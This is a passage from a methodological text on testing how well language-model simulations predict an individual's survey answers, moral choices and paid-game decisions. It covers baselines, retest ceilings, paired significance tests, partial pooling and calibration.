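The age of the language model matters to some extent. Park and colleagues' results with GPT-4o imply that its interview simulation matched people's answers on about 65% of the 150 survey questions, compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The older model was still about 6 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. In the mega-study, newer models did no better. GPT-5 explained 2.2% of deviation variance and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4.1 at its default settings. The more recent models that Zhang and Ma tested were also no more accurate on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. But neither the mega-study nor Zhang and Ma tested Claude Opus 5.5, so their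 results can't show how it would have done.

The best-supported explanation for the difference is how closely the inputs resemble the test questions, but the evidence does not separate this from the effect of the kind of question asked. Attitudes and facts about someone's life may be easier to predict than their reaction to an experiment, whatever the model knows about them. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the Columbia records would show how much of the difference comes from the language model, and adding more test-like questions to them would show how much comes from the inputs.

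### Agreement with the person or with a generic simulation

A simpler check doesn't need item means or repeated answers. The tester runs the language model once with no information about the person, and then counts how often the person's simulation agrees with this generic one and how often it agrees with the person. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants:

| Simulation's input | Agrees with the person | Agrees with the generic simulation |
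|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

The demographic simulation mostly gives the answers the language model would have given anyway.

An accurate simulation should sometimes agree with the generic one, because people often give typical answers. If the generic simulation gives everyone the same answer to a question, it can match at most the share of people who give the most common answer, which is about 59%. A simulation that copied every person perfectly would therefore agree with the generic one no more often than that. The simulation with rich inputs agrees with it 64% of the time, so it is still pulled slightly towards the generic answer.

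The generic simulation is an easy standard because a model can differ from it just by relying on a stereotype. Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with one that was given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. The simulation built from a short self-description matched this demographic simulation more closely than it matched the person, by 15.6 percentage points. The simulation built from the interview and survey answers matched the person more closely, but only by 3.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1).

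Some stereotyping remains even in the simulation with both inputs, which links people's views to their politics more strongly than it should. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 in the simulation with both inputs, and 0.57 in the demographic simulation.

Zhang and Ma found a similar distortion in answers to personality questions. Their twins' answers often grouped into the expected five traits, but for more than half of the questions, the strength of the link between question and trait differed from the human data, and the links were often stronger in the twins. Correcting each question's average with real answers from part of the sample almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores, but it hardly changed how well the twins' answers distinguished people on a given question.

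A model with this fault will probably do worst on people with unusual combinations of views, such as a conservative woman who favours stricter gun laws.

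## Whether accuracy carries over to other subjects and to choices with consequences

If a model does well mainly because its inputs resemble the test questions, its score may not hold for other kinds of questions. A model that predicts a woman's kidney choices might not predict who she would give the last intensive-care bed to, or what she would do with her own money.

### Predicting values from other values

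In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey into a test of value models. They rewrote 253 survey questions as statements such as "I feel very secure these days", and represented each of 93,279 respondents by the statements that matched their answers. For 800 of these people, they withheld the answers to 39 questions, three from each of 13 topics. They gave a language model 200 of each person's other statements and had it pick that person's answer to each of the 39 questions. They did this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

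Each question had a fine version, with about four options on average, and a coarse version that merged answers on the same side, such as "agree" and "agree strongly". These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Prediction | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
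| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Majority among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Even with 200 statements about the person, GPT-4o did worse than always predicting the world's most common answer. So did all ten untrained models in the study. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.7% on the coarse version. These models date from 2024, and the newer model in the Stanford study easily beat that baseline, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

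The trained model did much better, but it only slightly outperformed a simpler method, which finds the respondents whose answers most resemble the person's and predicts what most of them said. But that method needs a large pool of respondents. Its coarse score falls to 70.4% when it has 1,600 people to search instead of about 92,000.

The overall score doesn't show whether accuracy carries over between subjects, because the model usually saw other answers on the same topic as the withheld question. The results by topic are more useful. This table compares GPT-4o's coarse scores with and without the 200 statements:

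| Topic | Questions in the survey | No information | 200 statements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 12 | 37.2 | 72.8 | +35.6 |
| Migration | 10 | 32.4 | 52.7 | +20.3 |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 44 | 53.9 | 71.8 | +17.9 |
| Political interest and participation | 35 | 36.6 | 51.8 | +15.2 |
| Ethical values | 23 | 65.5 | 77.8 | +12.3 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 45 | 58.9 | 66.9 | +8.0 |
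| Corruption | 9 | 50.8 | 55.8 | +5.0 |
| Security | 21 | 71.8 | 75.3 | +3.5 |
| Science and technology | 6 | 67.1 | 67.7 | +0.6 |
| Political regimes | 25 | 65.4 | 65.8 | +0.4 |
| Economic values | 6 | 58.3 | 58.0 | −0.3 |
| Happiness and well-being | 11 | 79.7 | 78.6 | −1.1 |
| National priorities | 6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | −4.7 |

Jiang and colleagues list happiness among the topics that are easier to predict, and its score of 78.6% is the highest in the table. But GPT-4o did slightly better on happiness when given no information about the person. GPT-4o scored lower on religion, though almost half of that score came from the person's own statements. A tester therefore can't tell from accuracy alone how much the model has learned about a person's views on a subject.

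The three topics with only six questions show either almost no gain or a loss, perhaps because at most three related answers remained in the input. That can't be the whole explanation, since the topic of political regimes had 25 questions and also showed almost no gain. The gains may overstate what the model learned about individuals. Without the statements, GPT-4o's guesses were often less accurate than always choosing the most common answer, so the statements may have helped partly by correcting poor guesses about people in general.

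### Value profiles

A written summary of someone's values might carry over to new subjects better than a list of answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) took a step towards testing this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a short description of a person's values from a random selection of that person's ratings. A smaller language model then used this value profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. The researchers trained the smaller model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

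Their baseline is a demanding one. It is the same small model, trained on the same ratings but with no information about who gave them, so it learns how people in general respond. They then measured how much the average log score fell when the model had a profile, and compared this with the fall when it had the original ratings:

information preserved = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with ratings)

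Loss here is the log score. The profiles preserved more than 70% of the information on all four large datasets, which cover American opinion polls, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. Demographics did better than the profiles on the opinion polls, where they included political affiliation. They helped little on the other three datasets.

The 70% is easy to misread because it compares the profile with the ratings, not with a perfect model of the person. In an invented example, the loss is 0.90 with neither the ratings nor the profile, 0.80 with the ratings and 0.83 with the profile. The profile then preserves 70% (0.07/0.10) of the improvement from the ratings. But if a perfect model could reach a loss of 0.50, the profile achieves only about 18% (0.07/0.40) of the possible improvement.

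Neither study compares its scores with people's own consistency, so neither can show how close its models came to the limit that consistency sets. The World Values data contain only one answer per person to each question. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person has a single correct rating only to the extent that they are self-consistent.

Much of what the profiles captured was not specific to one person. Replacing each rater's own profile with whichever of two shared profiles fitted better still preserved 60% of the information on toxic language and 51% on the opinion polls. Eight shared profiles did about as well as individual ones. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. The moral dataset is also weaker evidence about people, because its "raters" appear to be several thousand written values rather than human participants.

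The accuracy of these profiles has not yet been shown to carry over, because a profile written from hate-speech ratings was tested only on more hate-speech ratings. The natural next experiment is to write profiles from one dataset and test them on another that the same people rated.

### Games for real money

The best evidence on choices with consequences comes from the five games in the Stanford study, in which participants' decisions affected how much they were paid. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. In the trust game, one player can send money that increases before it reaches the recipient, who then decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which count as two games. In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most in total if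 both cooperate, but each earns more individually by defecting.

Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Simulation from survey answers | 0.29 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Sample mean for each game | 0.28 |
| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 |
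| Simulation from demographics | 0.27 |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 0.24 |
| Participants' own retest | 0.21 |

The differences among the five prompted simulations are small enough to be due to chance. More information may even have hurt accuracy, since the correlations were 0.56 and 0.57 for the two simulations with the least information about the person and between 0.45 and 0.50 for the other three. The participants' retest correlation was 0.90, so their choices were much more predictable than the simulations' correlations suggest.

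Despite their apparent improvement, the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer. They could still beat the sample mean because the score is an average absolute error, which the median minimizes. If 70% of people cooperate (1) and 30% defect (0), predicting the mean of 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Predicting cooperation, the median choice, for everyone gives 0.30. The median is therefore a fairer baseline for these games, and the prompted simulations would probably look worse against it.

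The simulations' predictions leaned too far towards the choice that earns the player the most money. A player who cares only about money keeps everything in the dictator game, returns nothing in the trust game and contributes nothing to the pot, but real people often share. On the researchers' index of this tendency, participants scored 0.013, the demographic simulation 0.042 and the simulation with interviews and survey answers 0.043. Fine-tuning reversed the error but did not reduce it, as the model then predicted larger contributions than people made.

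Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how they act on those values under particular incentives. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation made relatively selfish people more generous but had less effect on people who were already generous. So two people could describe their generosity similarly but behave differently when nobody will find out. The researchers propose adding questions about how people would split money between themselves and others, or records of what people actually do.

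That account may explain why the interviews did not help, but not why the simulations leaned towards selfish choices. The demographic simulation leaned the same way without using a self-description, so the cause is more likely to be the language model's default predictions of how people play such games. If so, correcting the average with other participants' choices would remove some of the error, but it would not help the model distinguish a generous person from a selfish one.

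The money may not be the cause either. The games differ from the survey in subject and format as well as stakes, and the study did not include an unpaid version of them. Peng and colleagues found related errors in tasks that did not depend on such stakes. Their twins answered factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. The twins also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar, better one more popular.

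On questions about public life, however, the Columbia twins erred in the opposite direction from the simulated players. They were more willing than the people they modeled to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more inclined to believe that people are fair. Their answers also correlated less with people's answers when one answer was clearly more socially desirable. The two studies used different language models, so this may not be a single pattern. But a tester should check whether a value model predicts survey answers that are too virtuous and choices about dividing money that are too selfish.

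### The conflict over politics

Studies disagree about which subjects are easiest to predict, most clearly about politics. Peng and colleagues labelled each of their 164 outcomes by subject and, using a regression, found that correlations between twins and people were lower for political outcomes and higher for questions about personality, conflict and people's dealings with technology.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, May 2026) found that politics and values were among the subjects on which three language models best predicted people's survey answers, along with family and religion. Personality was among the worst. The data came from a long-running panel of Dutch households. The models were given a person's background and answers from before 2023, and predicted that person's answers from 2023 onwards. The input and test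 questions always came from different questionnaires. In one task, the models used answers to one-off surveys to predict answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, and in another they did the reverse.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies measured accuracy. Jia and colleagues ranked subjects by how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched the distribution of real ones. If 60% of people favour a policy and 60% of the simulations do too, the match on that question is perfect, even if the simulations are wrong about which people favour it. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling the predictions for a question among people leaves such a score unchanged. The Dutch study also compared each person's overall pattern of answers with the simulation's, but that comparison does not require the simulation to answer any particular question correctly either.

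Personal information improved the overall distribution of answers much more than it improved predictions of individual answers. On the regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 with no personal information matched 47.8% of people's answers. Background details raised this to 50.7%, and a profile with related earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. The distance between the simulated and real distributions, where zero means identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.375 and then to 0.306. Part of that fall is easy to achieve. A model that answers the same question 500 times with no personal information will tend to repeat itself, so almost any variation between simulated people brings the distribution closer to the real one.

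Jia and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of an exact match was how much people's answers to the question varied. The question's subject also mattered in an analysis that left out this variation, perhaps partly because questions on some subjects get more uniform answers. Even a model that knows nothing about the person can predict answers to such questions more easily.

The measures cannot explain why the language model did so much better on the policy questions in Twin-2K-500 than on the others. Ahn and colleagues looked at how well a model distinguishes people who answer the same question, as the mega-study did.

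A shortage of political information can't explain the conflict either, because the mega-study's twins had the full Twin-2K-500 record. The most likely explanation is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Someone's party and ideology are closely related to whether they support a government policy, but less informative about how they react to an unfamiliar political situation, such as hearing about someone who donates to both parties, the subject of one of the Columbia studies.

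The World Values results also suggest that "politics" is too broad a category. A person's statements raised GPT-4o's score by 15 points on questions about political interest and participation, but by less than half a point on questions about political regimes. In the Stanford study, survey answers were the better input for sections on attitudes, while interviews were better for religion, work, class and well-being. A value model's score on politics therefore depends on which political questions the tester asks and what related information the model has.

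### From hypothetical to real choices

Most value models learn from hypothetical choices. The kidney patients are invented, and the way people rank products in a conjoint survey has no consequences for them. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for a systematic difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real. Whether this bias makes a value model less accurate depends on which part of the model would change if the choices were real.

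Suppose a woman can give up $4 so that a stranger receives $6. In hypothetical choices, she puts a weight of 0.5 on each dollar to the stranger and 0.5 on each dollar of her own. The log-odds that she shares are 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, a probability of 73%, so the model predicts that she will share. Real money could change this in two ways:

| | Weight on the stranger's dollars | Weight on her own dollars | Probability that she shares |
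|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Real choice: she takes more care | 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Real choice: her own money matters more | 0.5 | 0.9 | 35% |

If real stakes only make her more careful, both weights grow by the same factor. The model's prediction is still the best one and is correct more often than in the hypothetical test. If real stakes instead make her own money matter more to her, the model predicts the wrong choice, however well it predicted hypothetical ones. A retest with hypothetical questions would not reveal the problem, because she could give the same generous answer every time.

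A tester can distinguish these cases with a modest number of real choices. The tester keeps the weights from the hypothetical choices and first multiplies them all by one number, chosen to fit the real choices. If the fit is still poor but improves a lot when the weight on the person's own money can change separately, the stakes have changed the person's priorities. The tester then needs a second batch of real choices for the final score.

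### Designing a transfer test

A good score on one kind of decision supports a claim about that kind only. If the model of the woman's kidney choices scores well on withheld kidney pairs, the tester can say it predicts her judgments about hypothetical patients described by the same features. To claim that it predicts her views on allocating medical care in general, the tester has to withhold all her choices about at least one other kind of allocation, such as intensive-care beds, and predict them from the kidney choices.

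Most people may agree about the beds, so equal accuracy on both kinds of decision doesn't show that the model carries over. The tester therefore needs a separate baseline and retest for each kind.

If the model does badly on the new kind of choice, the tester can investigate why by fitting a second model to some of her choices about beds and testing it on the rest. If the second model does well, her choices about beds were predictable and the kidney data lacked the information needed to predict them. If it also does badly, despite a high ceiling and plenty of choices to learn from, the method itself is probably unsuited to the task.

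To test the effect of stakes, the tester should vary only the stakes. The woman could divide a sum between two charities in a series of cases, some hypothetical and some real, in random order. If the tester pays out just one of the real cases, picked at random afterwards, the woman still has a reason to take each of them seriously. Nobody can make the kidney cases real in this way, so a test with charities supports a claim about kidneys only by analogy.

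The new decisions should also be absent from the language model's training text. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly preferred whichever option was preselected (the default effect) in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. The preference probably came from the published result in the training text. A famous moral dilemma carries the same risk, so the tester should write new cases.

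## Reaching a verdict on one person's model

Most of the figures so far are averages over hundreds of people, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model of one woman needs to know how well that model works. Her model could be poor even if the average is good, and her own answers are a much smaller sample to test it on.

### What an average leaves open

The best prompted simulation in the study by Park and colleagues matched 72.8% of people's survey answers. This average over 1,052 people is precise to within about half a percentage point. Accuracy for individuals varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, based on a rough calculation from the study's published test statistics. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six had a simulation that matched fewer than 66% of their answers.

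Luck explains only some of that variation, because on 150 questions it would produce a standard deviation of less than 4 points. Most of the rest must be real differences in how predictable people are or in how well the simulation captured them.

Testing a method on 1,052 people estimates how well it would work on other people, while testing one person's model estimates how well it would predict that person's other decisions. For someone whose simulation matched 72.8% of 150 answers, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues held out only about 36 to 60 choices per participant, so an accuracy of 80% for one participant has a margin of 10 to 13 points.

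### Groups whose models do worse

Part of the variation follows group lines. Park and colleagues compared the average accuracy of the best-predicted and worst-predicted group in several categories. These are the gaps between the two, in percentage points:

| Grouping | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and survey answers | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
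| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Richer information reduced the ideological gap by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2), to about the size of the gap in people's own consistency. The gap for religious attendance grew. The education figures are less reliable because only about 24 participants had not finished high school. Randomly shuffling people's education levels often produced a gap as large as 2.7 points.

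The rich simulation was least accurate for people without a high school diploma, people with household incomes under $10,000, and political moderates. These groups also changed their own answers most over two weeks, so their ceilings are probably lower, and much of the remaining gap may come from inconsistency that no model could predict. A tester can check this by comparing groups on the baseline-adjusted share as well as on accuracy.

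Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. But the twins did better on moderates, the opposite of the Stanford result, perhaps because the mega-study scored closeness, which favours people who answer near the middle of the scale. Suppose a moderate answers 3, 4 or 5 equally often on a scale from 1 to 7, and the model always predicts 4. It gets 33% exact matches but a closeness score of 0.89. If someone with strong views always answers 1 or 7, and the model picks the correct end 80% of the time, it gets 80% exact matches but a closeness score of only 0.80. The model therefore scores higher on the moderate by closeness, but higher on the person with strong views by exact matches, which the Stanford study counted.

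Ideology explained only about 8% of the variance in the rich simulation's accuracy across people, so accuracy varies almost as much within an ideological group as in the whole sample. A tester who knows that the woman is a moderate still has to test her model, because the average for moderates is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### One validation from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester withholds 100 of the woman's choices between two kidney patients, drawn at random from the kind of case the model will be used on. The model predicts 78 of them correctly, while guessing the most common answer among other people gets 65 right. Two weeks later, she answers a random 40 of the 100 again and makes the same choice on 33.

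The tester first works out how far luck could have moved the 78. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/100), or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 8 points either way, from 70 to 86%. The same calculation for the most common answer gives 56 to 74%. The two intervals overlap, but that is a poor way to compare two predictions of the same choices. The tester should look at which choices each one got right:

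| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56 | 22 | 78 |
| Model wrong | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

On 69 of the choices, the two predictions were the same and so cannot show which is better. The other 31 split 22 to 9 in the model's favour. If neither prediction were better, each of these would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 3% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The model's lead is 13 points, with a standard error of

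√(22 + 9 − 13²/100)/100 = 0.054

and a 95% interval of about 2 to 24 points.

If a tester publishes only the totals of 78 and 65, readers can't run this test, because the same totals can come from different splits. If the model had been right on all 65 choices that the most common answer got right, plus 13 more, the split would be 13 to 0, which would almost never happen by chance. If the model and the most common answer had never both been wrong on the same choice, the split would be 35 to 22, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

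Pairing also matters for comparisons across people. Park and colleagues preregistered tests that treat each type of simulation as if it had been tried on different people. With these tests, they found no significant difference on personality between the simulation with both inputs and the one with only the interview (*p* = 0.29). When they compared the two person by person, they found a significant difference (*p* < 0.001).

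Even with pairing, 100 choices are barely enough. If the woman's model really is 13 points better and disagrees with the most common answer this often, the test would reach the usual 5% threshold only about six times in ten. Reaching it eight times in ten would take about 160 choices. If a company tests 1,000 models that are no better than the most common answer, it should expect up to 25 of them to pass.

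The woman's test-retest agreement is 33/40, or 82.5%, so the model's normalized accuracy is 78/82.5, or 0.95, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.1. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.79, close to the bottom of that interval.

If the tester uses the person's retest agreement as the ceiling, the baseline-adjusted share is 13/17.5, or about 0.74. The same agreement is also consistent with a ceiling as high as 90.3%, which lowers the share to 13/25.3, or about 0.51. These estimates are quite different even before the tester accounts for chance.

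Redrawing the questions in a bootstrap shows how much the share varies by chance. With retest agreement as the ceiling, the middle 95% of the shares runs from about 0.1 to somewhere between 2 and 3. The upper end depends on how often the woman's changed answers fall on choices that the two predictions missed. In about one redraw in a hundred, her retest agreement is below the baseline, which makes the share meaningless.

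The distance from baseline to ceiling is 17.5 points, but with only 40 repeated choices it could plausibly be from about 3 to 32, and dividing by a number close to 3 produces very large shares. With the higher ceiling, the distance is safely above zero, and the interval for the share is roughly 0.1 to just under 1. The rich simulation in the Stanford study covered 65% of the distance from the demographic simulation to the participants' retest. Its interval was much narrower, 63 to 66%, because the figure averages over 1,052 people.

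The tester can reasonably conclude that the model predicts the woman's kidney choices better than always guessing the most common answer would. The data do not show whether the model closes a small part of the gap between that baseline and the limit set by her own consistency, or nearly all of it. This evidence may be enough if the model will only suggest an answer for her to check, but not if it will decide in her place.

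### Dividing the questions between test and retest

The woman gave 140 answers, 100 for the test and 40 for the retest. The right split depends on what the tester wants to know. If that is only whether the model beats the baseline, the retest doesn't help, and using all 140 answers for the test would reduce the standard error of the model's lead from 5.4 to 4.6 points.

To estimate the share, the tester needs both. For numbers like these, with *n* test choices and *m* repeated ones, a rough formula is

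(standard error of the share)² ≈ 5.2/*n* + 2.6/*m*

This treats luck in the test and luck in the retest as unrelated, and it understates the risk of very large shares, but it is good enough for comparing designs:

| Test choices | Repeated choices | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.34 |
| 82 | 58 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 70 | 0.33 |

The best split has about 1.4 test choices for each repeated one, but splits ranging from 100 test choices and 40 repeats to 70 of each do almost as well. Only the design with 20 repeats is clearly worse.

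The 95% interval narrows slowly as the tester collects more answers. Narrowing it to about ±0.2 would take roughly 1,500 answers, about 880 for the test and 620 for the retest. A participant who finished all five sessions of the kidney study gave only 300.

An easier option is to choose pairs on which other people disagree. If the baseline were 50% and the woman still repeated 82.5% of her choices, the baseline would be 32.5 points below the ceiling. With 100 test choices and 40 repeats, the standard error for a model with the same share would fall from 0.34 to about 0.20. She would probably be less consistent on such pairs, which would offset some of the gain.

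### Borrowing from other people's answers

When the woman's own data are thin, other people's answers can help. A hierarchical model assumes that each person's value for some quantity comes from a spread of values across people, and estimates the spread and the individual values together. The result for one person is a compromise, which statisticians call partial pooling:

estimate = *w* × her own figure + (1 − *w*) × the group's average

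*w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true values across people and *σ* is the standard error of her own figure. The fewer answers she has given, the larger *σ* is and the more the estimate relies on the group.

Her retest agreement, 82.5% with a standard error of 6 points, is a good candidate for pooling. Suppose other people who repeated the same pairs averaged 80%, and their true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. Then *w* is one half, and the pooled estimate is about 81%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. She would need to repeat about 80 choices to get the same precision from her own answers alone.

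Pooling works the same way for the weights inside a value model. Suppose her choices suggest a weight of 1.4 for each dependent child, with a standard error of 0.6, while other people's weights average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then *w* is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2, and the pooled weight is 0.76. If she answers four times as many pairs and the estimate stays at 1.4, the standard error halves to 0.3, *w* rises to 0.5, and the pooled weight becomes 1.0. Pooling is therefore most useful when the standard error of her own estimate is much larger than the standard deviation across people. It does little for someone who has answered thousands of pairs.

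Partial pooling keeps a separate estimate for each person, unlike training one model on everybody's data. Keswani and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on pooled choices, and it made more errors than the networks they trained for each person. This is weak evidence about the effect of pooling, because the models differed in type as well as in training data.

A learning curve from Park and colleagues shows how many other people it can take. They trained decision trees to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers, using different numbers of other participants:

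| Other participants who answered the target question | Accuracy | Lead over the most common answer (59.3%), in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% | −1.7 |
| 50 | 60.9% | +1.6 |
| 100 | 66.9% | +7.6 |
| 200 | 69.8% | +10.5 |
| 400 | 71.2% | +11.9 |
| 841 | 72.6% | +13.3 |

With data from 25 other people, the trees did worse than always giving the most common answer. The trees had to learn every pattern from scratch, so a model with a few weights would need data from fewer people.

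The model's accuracy is riskier to pool. If models of other people average 85% and this woman's gets 78%, partial pooling will raise the estimate for her model because it assumes she is typical of the group. That assumption is most likely to fail for an unusual person. The tester should report the unpooled accuracy of her model first and give any pooled figure separately.

### Whether the model is unsure where the person wavers

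A model's predicted probabilities should be higher for choices the person makes consistently than for choices on which she wavers. The usual check is calibration, which means that about 70% of the predictions made with 70% probability should be correct. Calibration is necessary, but a model can be calibrated and still contain very little information about the person.

Park and colleagues had their simulations state a probability for every answer option for 200 participants. All three versions were well calibrated, and the demographic simulation was the best calibrated. But its Brier score was only 3% better than that of a forecast that gives everyone the sample's own distribution of answers. The interview simulation's score was 21% better than that forecast's, and the score of the simulation with both inputs was 28% better.

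Calibration also doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from the person's inconsistency or from gaps in the model. Suppose the model gives patient A an 80% chance of being chosen on many pairs, and the woman does choose A on 80% of them. She might have an 80% chance of choosing A on every pair. Or she might always choose A on four fifths of the pairs and always choose B on the rest, and the model can't separate the two groups. The model is equally well calibrated in both cases, but on a retest she would change 32% of her answers in the first case (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and none in the second.

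The retest can therefore separate them. If the model states *q* and is calibrated, and *p* is the woman's own probability of choosing A, then across the pairs given that *q*

share of answers she changes = 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 2 × variance of *p*

Because a variance cannot be negative, the share of answers she changes should not exceed 2*q*(1 − *q*), apart from chance. If the share is about that high, the model's uncertainty comes entirely from her wavering. If it is lower, some of the uncertainty comes from the model's failure to capture her settled views. If it is higher, the model is overconfident.

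Suppose the model gave a 90% probability to the patient she was more likely to choose on 24 of the 40 repeated pairs, and 65% on the other 16. If these probabilities are right, the expected number of changed answers is at most 24 × 0.18 + 16 × 0.455, or 11.6. She changed 7, so the model seems to be missing some of her settled views. If it had given 97% on all 40, the limit would be 2.3, and 7 changes would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

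The tester can also check which pairs the woman answered differently the second time. If 5 of the 7 changes are among the 16 pairs on which the model was unsure, that is the pattern expected of a good model, but chance alone would put at least 5 there about 8% of the time. With 40 repeated pairs, this check can expose a badly overconfident model, but it will rarely confirm that a model has found the particular cases on which the woman wavers.

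The kidney study offers some evidence that a model's fitted weights can help identify which pairs a person finds difficult. Keswani and colleagues scored the repeated pairs with weights fitted to participants' other choices, and found that response stability fell by about 4 percentage points for each unit that the log-odds moved towards zero. If the fitted probabilities were exactly right, stability would fall from 88% to 73% as the log-odds moved from 2 to 1. The fitted odds are therefore more useful for ranking pairs by difficulty than for predicting how often someone will change their answer.

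### Errors that void a verdict

Some mistakes make the result unusable however many questions the tester asks. Most of them leave a trace in the numbers:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The input gives away answers | The model scores well above the highest possible ceiling, or its lead disappears when the tester removes the suspect questions |
| The tester chose the prompt or settings on the test choices | The score drops on a batch that nobody has used |
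| The baseline is too weak | Against a better baseline, the choices that only one prediction got right split about evenly |
| The model has learned nothing specific to the person | Models of other people predict her choices about as well |
| The repeated choices are easier than the rest | The most common answer is right on, say, 85% of the repeated choices but 52% of the others |
| She remembered her first answers | She repeats far more of her answers after an hour than after two weeks, even on close calls |
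| The model picked up a passing mood | Its score falls on answers from another day, while the baseline's does not |
| The tester dropped unusable predictions | The four cells of the comparison table add up to fewer than 100 |

Luck can produce weak versions of several of these patterns, so the tester should look for differences too large to fit within the intervals. If the ceiling is 90, a model's score of 93 could be luck, but a score of 99 needs another explanation.

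The same 140 answers gave a normalized accuracy of 0.95 and baseline-adjusted shares of 0.74 and 0.51. A tester who picks the measure afterwards can therefore make the model look nearly perfect or mediocre, and readers can't detect this from the reported score. The tester should write down the baseline, the ceiling and the pass mark before running the model. Park and colleagues registered their metrics and main analyses in advance, and state which simulations they added later. With about 100 choices from one person, the only pass mark the data can usually support is a clear lead over a good baseline.
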